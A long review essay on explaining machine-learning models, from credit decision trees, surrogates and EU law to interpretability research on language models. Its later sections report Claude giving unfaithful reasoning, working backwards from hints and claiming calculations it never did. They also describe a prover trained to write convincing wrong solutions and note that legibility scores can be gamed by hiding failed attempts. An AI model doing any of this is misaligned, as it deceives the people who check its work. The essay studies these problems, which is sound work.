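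Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that decision trees and rule lists are not really comprehensible, and that people need a program to explain even these models. The conclusion depends on their definition, which requires a person to find a sufficient reason just by inspecting the model. They expect people to relate far better to the two-condition rule than to the five-condition one, but they ran no experiments with readers. Their expectation is plausible, though Kononenko's doctors rejected rules for being too short. The better argument for removing conditions is that unnecessary ones can mislead. For example, Omar might read his path and conclude that his high income helped him.

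### What a sufficient reason hides

Ruth's path through the bank's original loan table had four tests, and her sufficient reason has two values, which are debt payments at 45% of income and three accounts in good standing. If she had more than two late payments, she would have failed test 2 because of her debts. If she had two or fewer, she would have reached test 4 and failed either there or at test 5. The bank would have refused her regardless of how many late payments she had or how old her accounts were.

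This explanation is half as long as the path and exactly true, but it leaves out the age of her accounts. Account age didn't affect the refusal, but it decides the outcome once she has four accounts, so it is the one fact that could have warned her against opening a fourth.

A contrastive explanation seems to suit Ruth better. It is a smallest set of inputs that could change the output if only they changed. Ruth has two such explanations, one being her debts and the other her number of accounts in good standing. But opening an account also lowers the average age of her accounts, so she would be changing more than one input. Researchers have worked on building such constraints into the calculation, but someone has to know about each constraint and write it down.

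An output can also have several sufficient reasons. An applicant who meets all four of Omar's conditions has two, A with B and C with D. If the bank shows her only the second, she may think that selling her home would lose her the loan. In fact, she would be refused only if she stopped meeting at least one condition in each pair. Any change that flips the output must alter at least one condition in every sufficient reason, so a program can work out all the smallest changes from a complete list of sufficient reasons, and all the sufficient reasons from a complete list of smallest changes. The two lists can differ greatly in length. If any one of ten separate pairs of conditions is enough for approval, an applicant who meets all twenty conditions has ten sufficient reasons, but there are 1,024 smallest changes that would lose her the loan.

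Ordered lists of rules are harder to shorten than trees. Consider this one:

1. Refuse anyone with more than two late payments and debt payments above 40% of income.
2. Otherwise, approve anyone with an income above £30,000.
3. Refuse everyone else.

If the list approves a woman under rule 2, her income looks like the reason. But rule 1 would refuse someone with the same income who also has three late payments and heavy debts. A correct reason must therefore include something that keeps rule 1 from applying, such as her low debts. With more rules, a reader has to check every earlier rule that gives a different answer, and sometimes the later ones too.

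Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether any change to the inputs would change a rule list's output is NP-complete, so in the worst cases every known method takes time that grows explosively with the size of the list. They infer that people shouldn't be expected to answer such questions by hand. That is reasonable for long lists, but the proof is about how the difficulty grows, so it doesn't show that a reader can't handle a list of ten rules. In the alien experiments, people could answer counterfactual questions about lists of up to ten rules, though they were slow and made more mistakes.

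### Counting inputs instead of tests

The number of tests on a path can overstate how much a reader has to take in. If a path checks that debt payments are below 60% of income, then above 20%, then below 40%, the reader can merge the three tests into "between 20% and 40%". In *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) therefore count the different inputs on a path and call this number the path's explanation size.

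Merging the tests on a finished path leaves the model unchanged, but Souza and colleagues also build trees that allow more merging, which means choosing a different model. At each node, CART, a standard program for learning trees, picks the test that splits the cases into the least mixed groups. Their program uses a similar score but favors inputs already used on the path by 3%, so it adds a new input only if that input is clearly better. They limited both programs to trees of depth six and compared them on 20 datasets, some of which appear below.

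| Dataset | Accuracy (new program) | Accuracy (CART) | Inputs per explanation (new program) | Inputs per explanation (CART) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card defaults | 82.0% | 81.9% | 1.45 | 4.29 |
| Faults in electric drives | 87.4% | 80.1% | 2.94 | 4.03 |
| Letter recognition | 44.9% | 47.9% | 3.34 | 5.50 |
| Poker hands | 52.9% | 55.0% | 1.80 | 4.30 |
| Average of all 20 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 2.93 | 3.97 |

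On average, explanations needed about a quarter fewer inputs, and accuracy hardly changed. For credit card defaults, most explanations could mention just one or two facts about the customer.

One might expect trees with few inputs per path to be very deep, since they have to test the same inputs repeatedly. Souza and colleagues prove that the cost is limited. For any set of n cases, some tree classifies all of them correctly, keeps its largest explanation size as small as possible, and has

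depth ≤ 2d + log₂ n

where d is the smallest depth that any correct tree could have. With 1,000 cases, the extra term is about ten. They also prove that it isn't always possible to have the best value of both measures in one tree.

Explanation size doesn't count repeated tests on the same input, but it does count inputs that a sufficient reason would leave out. Omar's path tests four different inputs, so its explanation size is four, even though two values settle the answer. Merging repeated tests helps only someone who is reading the reasons for a result. A person who uses the tree to work out a new case still has to do each test in turn. Souza and colleagues base their interest in short paths on experiments by Piltaver and colleagues, but those experiments measured how deep the answer was in the tree. They did not compare a path of six tests on two inputs with a path of six tests on six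 inputs.

### Cutting a tree to a size limit

Programs that learn decision trees normally prune them. The lowest branches are based on few examples and often reflect accidents in the data, so removing them makes the tree smaller and more accurate on new cases. Catlett (*Overpruning Large Decision Trees*, 1991) studied what happens when pruning continues past that point, until the tree fits within Michie's human window.

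His algorithm looks for the subtree whose removal would raise the estimated error least per node saved. It replaces that subtree with a leaf or with one of the subtree's own branches, and repeats this until the tree is within the limit. An earlier version ignored the number of nodes saved, so it tended to trim the ends of branches when removing one large subtree would have raised the error less.

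Catlett tested this on ten noisy datasets, including records of thyroid disorders and positions from the game Othello. On all ten, trees trained on all the training data were more accurate than trees trained on half of it, but they were also roughly 30% to 90% larger, and so harder to read. Cutting the large trees down reduced their accuracy on nine of the ten datasets. Even so, the cut trees were more accurate on every dataset than trees of the same size trained on a tenth of the data. The larger sample had led to better choices of test, and many of those tests remained after the cutting.

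If the bank makes its decisions with the cut tree, the explanation is exact but the model is less accurate. If it keeps the large tree for decisions and shows customers the cut one, some customers will receive reasons for a decision that the bank didn't make. Catlett measured tree size but not comprehension, and he called for a study of the tradeoff between accuracy and what people can understand.

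### Surrogate trees

A small tree that stands in for a larger model is a surrogate. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, describe a way to build one for any model that they can run, without looking inside it. The main difficulty is that a tree divides its data at every node, so the deeper nodes have few examples to learn from. Their program gets around this in four steps:

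1. It estimates how the inputs are distributed in the training data.
2. At each leaf, it generates new inputs that would reach that leaf.
3. It runs the original model on these inputs and records the outputs.
4. It uses the results to choose the best test for splitting the leaf, and continues until the tree reaches the chosen size.

The usual measure of success is fidelity:

fidelity = test inputs on which the tree and the model agree ÷ all test inputs

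For two-class outputs, Bastani and colleagues instead use the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1. By these measures, their trees imitated the original models better than CART's did on every problem they tried.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still make serious errors. Suppose a bank's model approves 95% of applicants. A surrogate with a single leaf marked "approve" has 95% fidelity and is wrong about every refusal. Another surrogate might have 97% fidelity but make all its errors on self-employed applicants. Its average fidelity over all test inputs would be the same if those errors were scattered at random.

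Fidelity also compares only the models' outputs, not how the models reached them. One model that Bastani and colleagues studied moves a cart to keep a pole on it upright. In the simulation, the cart's position and velocity were so closely correlated that the controller could use either to choose its action. A surrogate that used velocity where the controller used position could therefore score very well but make wrong predictions when the cart started from somewhere else. Such errors are especially likely with counterfactual questions, which often involve combinations of inputs that are rare in the test data.

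Two surrogates of the same model can also differ from each other. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same test. The tests matched 52% of the time with 2,000 generated inputs per node and 67% with 20,000. With an older method, the figures were 22% and 25%. So even with the better method and more data, about a third of the tests a reader sees may depend on chance.

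Finally, a surrogate can be faithful to a bad model. The model in their main example predicted the risk of diabetes from 384 features of a patient's record, and its F1 score against the real diagnoses was only 0.24. A perfect surrogate would predict diabetes just as poorly. A model's flaws can be a reason to build a surrogate, since a readable copy may help people find them.

Bastani and colleagues found such a problem using their surrogate, which counted patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. They confirmed that the pattern was also in the original model and the data. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year and received advice that lowered their risk. The pattern linking asthma to pneumonia probably arose in a similar way. A ranking of features by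 overall importance would have missed the cholesterol pattern because it applied only to this group.

They also tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about the diabetes model from a surrogate tree with 31 nodes and from a much shorter list of rules. They were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02). One question asked which part of the explanation mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 91% answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the list.

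A correct answer about a surrogate may still be wrong about the original model. Few studies check for this, but the researchers did so for four of the diabetes questions by working out the right answers from the original model. The tree gave the right answer to all four and the list to three. Four questions are too few to establish an error rate, but the mismatch shows how a student could read the list correctly and still learn something false about the model.

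### Small trees from the start

A bank can avoid the gap between a model and its surrogate by using a model small enough to show. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces accuracy. Bastani and colleagues write that it often does, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite studies from 1979 onwards as evidence that simple models can match complex ones in some domains. Some of these simple models are points systems short enough to memorise.

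The two claims are compatible, because the accuracy of a shallow tree depends on the task. In the experiments by Souza and colleagues, trees of depth six were more than 99% accurate at detecting whether a room was occupied, but less than 50% accurate at recognising letters. A tree of that depth has at most 64 leaves, which is probably too few for all the shapes that 26 letters can take. On the datasets that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used, making trees deeper than six or eight levels did not significantly improve accuracy.

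Finding the best small tree is also a hard computing problem. CART chooses one test at a time and never changes earlier ones, so it can miss a smaller tree that is just as good. Other programs search combinations of tests for the most accurate tree of a given depth, or for an accurate tree with few leaves. Souza and colleagues note that these searches can take too long on large datasets.

### The truth and the whole truth

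In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish two ways an explanation can fall short, by being unsound or by being incomplete. An explanation is sound if each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth") and complete if it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). Showing a single path makes an explanation less complete, while using a surrogate makes it less sound.

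The researchers built a program that recommended songs in two stages. It found artists by looking at people with similar taste, then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to the recommendations, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the program had picked each song. The researchers scored each participant's understanding as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

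| Explanation of the choice of song | Coverage of the rest of the system | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Based on the real 100 trees | Full | Three of the four best scores, and the most trust |
| One surrogate tree | Medium | Mostly low scores |
| Based on the real 100 trees | Low | Among the worst scores |
| Surrogate with a single test | Full | Second-best average score, and the least trust |

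Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, although the researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest one to overwhelm people. People who read the crude surrogate along with a full overview understood the system better than people who read accurate details without one. The first group also thought their explanations were most worth the effort, even though they didn't trust them. One of them couldn't see why the program kept using only loudness.

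People who saw the real trees spent so much time on them that they looked at the overview about half as often as those who saw the single test. Even this more accurate version was incomplete, since each sheet showed only four of the 100 trees.

Readers were also bad at noticing what an explanation left out. When they rated its accuracy and completeness separately, the two scores differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People with accurate but incomplete explanations and people with complete but inaccurate ones both rated theirs as slightly more accurate than complete. All 17 readers assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs.

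With four or five people in each group, the study can suggest these patterns but not establish them. The versions also differed in several ways at once, because the more complete ones added a flow chart of the whole process, more information about similar listeners and a confidence score. The flow chart probably accounted for much of the difference, while only two people mentioned the score.

A larger experiment at Cardiff University varied the depth of a surrogate tree directly. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) asked 57 psychology students to predict which of two regions a wine came from, a task an AI system had learned to do almost perfectly. All the students saw seven measurements of each wine. Some also saw a tree of depth one, two or three that approximated the AI's behaviour.

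Students with a tree of any depth were much more accurate than those without one, but depth made little difference to accuracy. Decisions took about three times as long with trees of depth three as with trees of depth one. Students with deeper trees also said they understood the AI better and trusted it more. Those with trees of depth one or two trusted the AI less than students who had no explanation, which fits the distrust of the single-test surrogate in the music study.

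The deepest tree made people more confident and slower, but not clearly more accurate. The task may have been too easy to show a gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think accuracy had reached a ceiling, and that the benefits of depth probably stop somewhere beyond the three levels they tested. Because the AI was almost always right, the experiment also couldn't separate learning about the AI from learning about wine. A surrogate of a model that makes mistakes would be a harder test.

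The students' accuracy fell when the researchers took the trees away. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that the trees had helped the students learn. That may be true, but by then these students had seen 60 more wines than the group without trees had before its test.

### What European law accepts

European Union law limits how much banks and credit agencies can leave out when they explain automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this right requires. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the person wanted to know how the assessment worked.

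The Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the processing is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

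An exact tree with thousands of branches would presumably fail this standard. A short surrogate might also fail if its rules are not the ones the company applied. The Court said it could be enough, for example, to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

That is close to a contrastive explanation and has the same weakness. If the bank told Ruth that a fourth account in good standing would have changed the result, it would also have to warn her about the age of her accounts, even though their age played no part in the original refusal.

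## Explanations of the inner workings of language models

An explanation of a credit model can at least refer to facts that a customer recognises, such as debts and accounts, because the model starts from them. Large language models are neural networks that instead read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce new text one token at a time. Most of their hidden units have no name, so researchers have to find parts worth naming before they can explain how a model reached an output.

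Hidden units, or neurons, are poor units for an explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes a method that uses features instead. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the network that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, rather than an input variable as in the bank example. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing one output.

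### Making an attribution graph

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and the layers between them process the information at each token. The method replaces the neurons in these processing layers and leaves the attention layers alone. It has six steps:

1. The researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to produce the same outputs as the layers of neurons. Training penalises it both for inaccuracy and for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
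2. They run one prompt through the model, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They remove the features and links that have little influence on the output.
5. They look at examples of text that activate each remaining feature and give the feature a label.
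6. They merge features with similar roles into groups, called supernodes, and draw a simplified diagram of the groups.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the third step simple. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

contribution = activity of s × weight of the connection from s to t

and the total input to a feature is the sum of the contributions it receives.

The fourth step also has to count indirect influence. The program ignores the signs of the contributions and scales them so that the ones entering each node add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

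B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct links, A² covers paths with two links, and so on. Suppose a feature supplies half of another feature's input, and that feature supplies 40% of the output's input. The first feature then has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the output along that path.

Before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. After pruning, it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too much to interpret all at once. The table shows the results when they pruned the graph for one short prompt to different degrees. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors and deleted nodes.

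| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 points of completeness, but going from 137 to 236 adds only four, so a reader of the largest graph has almost a hundred more nodes to look at for very little gain. The score is an average, like the fidelity of a surrogate tree, so it can't show whether pruning removed the step a particular reader wanted to know about.

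### From the graph to a readable summary

In one published example, Ameisen and colleagues gave a small 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG".

Three features in the graph are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts or capitalisations, but they all link to the same later features, because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. The researchers therefore merged them into one box. After they did this throughout the graph, it had three main paths. "Digital" leads to a box for writing a D in the right position, "Analytics" to one for an A, and "Group" to one for a G. All three lead to a box labelled "say DAG", which makes that output more likely. Other boxes represent being inside an acronym and coming after its initial N.

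This summary is short and uses only ordinary words. To check it, the researchers reversed the activity of each group of features in the original model and measured the effect on the other groups. Reversing the group for a word weakened the group for its initial, as expected from the diagram. The "say DA" group weakened when they reversed either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group. But they kept attention fixed during these tests and, for each group, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. The tests are therefore better evidence that the links exist than of how strong they are.

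A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports a more demanding test. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Texas formed an intermediate step, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would have been unlikely if the Texas features had played no part in the original answer.

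### Where faithfulness is lost

An attribution graph describes a surrogate that does not always behave like the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested a surrogate of a small model, with the neurons replaced and no error nodes, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original predicted incorrectly or very confidently, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

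Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly for the prompt in question, but nobody can interpret those nodes or trace where their activity comes from. In one case, a user deliberately scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its cause.

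Even when the outputs match, the surrogate may reach them in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder, whose features can write to many layers at once, with an older kind with separate features for each layer. On a prompt about countries and capitals, the older kind showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The new kind collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model builds up the concept over several layers.

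To measure such differences, the researchers made the same change in the surrogate and in the original model. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over later layers, so long chains of influence are less trustworthy than short ones.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why information moved from one token to another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph correctly attributes the answer to a feature that is active after the letter B in the question, but it doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945, which most readers would want to know. Later work by Kamath and others made some progress on explaining attention, although the resulting attention circuits are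 usually not simple.

The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes an inactive feature explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for well-known names suppress them. If a question about an obscure person wrongly triggers this suppression, the model may make up an answer. The fact that the "can't answer" features are inactive is then a crucial part of the explanation, but the graph leaves those features out by default.

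A graph can correctly show a feature's effects even when the feature's label is wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the mistake because there are only 10,000 such sums and they could check the feature on all of them. A similar mistake about a feature for refusing requests would be much harder to find, because nobody can list every text that might activate it.

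The grouping depends on the researchers' judgment because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groups they needed. They left readers to decide whether the groups made sense. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary parts. The completeness score of 0.70 therefore applies to the pruned graph, not to the diagrams that most people will read.

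### The time it takes to read one

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published mostly successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. If a graph takes three hours and failures take as long as successes, one satisfying insight takes about 12 hours. Current models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each token would have its own graph.

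These figures come from the researchers who built the tools. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interactive program for exploring the graphs is fairly complex and takes time to learn. They also judged for themselves whether they had gained "satisfying insight", rather than answering test questions about the model. An outsider might take longer or learn less, just as students did worse than experts on the hardest questions about Piltaver's small trees.

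More people can now try Anthropic's circuit-tracing method. In May 2025, the company released it for use with other companies' models, along with a website for exploring the graphs it produces (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work. Their experience should help show whether the method works outside Anthropic, but they are also specialists.

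### Training a model to have smaller circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models to be easier to interpret from the start, rather than building a surrogate for a finished model. In an ordinary "dense" model, nearly every neuron connects to all the units in the neighbouring layers. The researchers trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, which removed those connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

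The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it well with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model equally good at predicting Python code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

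The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. A second is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and calls for two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers saw that this method should make two kinds of mistake:

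- A long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with too few brackets.
- An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average, so the model would close a simple list with too many.

The researchers tested both predictions, and both were right. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The correct predictions are good evidence that the researchers understood the explanation, because they used it to answer counterfactual questions about inputs they had not yet tried. But this is evidence only about their own comprehension, and they had designed the models.

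Interpreting a sparse circuit took about one researcher-day, even though the three chosen tasks looked simple. An attribution graph takes a few hours to interpret, but it explains only one output for one prompt, while a sparse circuit explains how the model does a whole task. The researcher-day also included removing leftover nodes by hand and testing the descriptions.

Sparse models have smaller circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most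 capable models.

They also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one by training translators between the two models' activity. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This approach might make sparse circuits useful for models that people already have, but the sparse model would again be a surrogate, and it might not work the same way as the dense model.

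The circuits do not make the whole network readable. The components in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. To understand everything these components do, a person would have to follow the other connections too.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to interpret one weight at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Lipton's point about size also still applies, since a network with ten million weights is not readable as a whole even if each weight is. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable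 models to produce extremely large circuits, which people might need automated help to interpret.

### Turning a model's activity into words

People reading a graph or a circuit have to work out what each part means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns the activity at one point in a model directly into a list of words. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026), introduces the idea with a comparison to the human brain. People don't notice how their brain adjusts their posture, but they can describe a plan to go shopping. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model can similarly report some of its own activity.

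The lens estimates which words a pattern of activity tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. At each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in activity affected the final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J. For a pattern of activity h, the lens calculates

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into scores for tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest scores form the list. Averaging over many prompts matters because it separates what the activity generally tends to make the model say from what it happens to do in one context.

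For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence. At one point midway through it, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". This is far easier to read than an attribution graph, and nobody had to label anything.

But the list covers only a small part of the model's activity. The part that the lens can put into words varied by layer but never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. This share doesn't measure how much that part affects the model's answers, which Gurnee and colleagues tested separately. They had the model think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model named its choice, they swapped it for another item in the category. The table shows how often the new item appeared among the model's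 five most likely answers, depending on which part of the activity they swapped.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| The lens's own pattern for each word | 88% |
| The part of the concept that the lens can put into words | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

The part that the lens could put into words made up only 6–7% of a typical concept's variance, but it had far more influence on the answer than its size suggests. Some of this extra influence is built into the method, because the lens is designed to find activity that affects which words the model produces. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some such relationship. They also report that the model could still write fluently when this activity was suppressed but became worse at more complex internal reasoning, a result that the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee.

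Another experiment shows that the list can be incomplete. The model received one of two tasks before reading the same passage. When the task was to say when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens. When the task was to continue the passage, "past" never appeared, although the model correctly continued in the past tense. It was using information about tense that the lens did not show. A reader who doesn't find a word such as "trick" in the list therefore can't conclude that the concept played no part.

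The lens also normally finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It describes machine concepts in human words, which carries the risk that Hewitt and colleagues hoped to avoid by inventing new words. For example, Gurnee and colleagues report that "panic" can appear in the lens during safety tests. A reader who assumes the word means what it would in a person may be reading in more than the evidence supports. The swapping experiments measured changes in the model's answers, so they don't show how accurately people would predict its behaviour from the lists.

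### Reasoning that is easy to follow but untrue of the model

Most people who want to know how a language model reached an answer will read the reasoning it writes out, often called its chain of thought, rather than look at its internal activity. This text can be legible, meaning easy for a person to follow and check, without being faithful to the calculation inside the model.

In Anthropic's study of addition, the attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows two sets of features working in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, the other determines its last digit, and together they produce 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you carry the 1. This explanation is easy to follow and can be used to check that the answer is 95, but it doesn't describe how the model calculated it. Anthropic suggests that the model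 learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation.

Readers need to know about the two sets of features if they want to predict which sums the model will get wrong, because the school method would lead them to expect the wrong kinds of mistake. If they only want to know whether 95 is the right answer, the school method is enough.

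In harder cases, unfaithful reasoning can also hide a wrong answer. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the hinted answer. Readers who saw only the text could mistake those steps for an independent check of the answer.

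### Training solutions to be checkable

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, studied legibility on its own. The researchers wanted a model to give solutions that people could check, whether or not the text reflected how the model had reached its answers. They used primary-school maths problems and asked contractors to judge each solution within 45 seconds.

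The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. The contractors were slower and less accurate at judging these solutions than ones from before the training. Some of that decline may be due to length, since a 45-second limit makes long solutions harder to judge even if every line is clear. But length doesn't explain why the researchers themselves found text unintelligible.

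Their remedy was to train the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then receives one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. The reward depends on how convincing the verifier finds a solution compared with the average for that problem:

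- A solution that is more convincing than average and fits the role earns its score.
- A solution that is more convincing than average but doesn't fit the role loses the same amount.
- Any other solution gets −1.

The verifier then trains again on a mixture that includes the prover's latest attempts, and the cycle repeats. The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. Without it, the prover might learn to write solutions that convince the verifier but are no easier to check.

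By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as solutions from before training, and the model had become substantially more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid it by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate proof for the reader. That would make the answer easier to check, but readers might learn little from the proof about how the model found the answer.

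The most useful result may be that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check, although the training never used people's judgments. This depended on the verifier's size. Training worked well when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, but became unstable when it was ten times smaller than that. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

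Training also made the sneaky solutions more subtle, and contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Still, a company that used the method would produce a model that can write convincing wrong solutions on request. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are easy to find in school maths but not in most areas where people would want to check a model's work.

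### Using weaker models to measure legibility

Having people check solutions is slow, so some researchers measure legibility automatically. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) combines two kinds of measure. The first is efficiency, which covers the length of the reasoning, how often it repeats itself and how often it changes direction. The second gives a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning to continue, and counts the reasoning as more legible if the weaker model succeeds.

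Continuing someone else's reasoning is a demanding test because the reader has to use the text, not just like it. As with Michie's highest standard for learning programs, the result means little without a comparison. A weaker model may reach the right answer because it could have solved the problem alone, or because the text already contained most of the solution.

The efficiency measures are easier to calculate, but it is also easier to score well on them without giving a useful explanation. The length score is 1/n for a text of n tokens, so halving the text doubles the score. A model that wrote only its final answer would score extremely well, even though readers would have no reasoning to check.

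Penalising changes of direction could also reduce faithfulness. Suppose a model tries one method, reaches a contradiction and switches to another. Including the failed attempt makes the text harder to follow but a better record of what happened, and a reader might infer from it that the model was uncertain. Training a model to omit such attempts would improve its legibility score but remove evidence that someone checking the model might need.

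*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* cites a 2026 study by Arike and others as evidence that long-winded reasoning makes weak models worse at overseeing stronger ones. It also claims that such reasoning burdens human readers, but the research it cites for this dates from 1999 to 2019, before current reasoning models existed. That research makes the claim plausible but can't show how much reasoning text people can check before they start to miss mistakes. Kirchner's contractors provide more direct evidence, though only for short maths problems with a 45-second limit.

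## Readers who think they have understood

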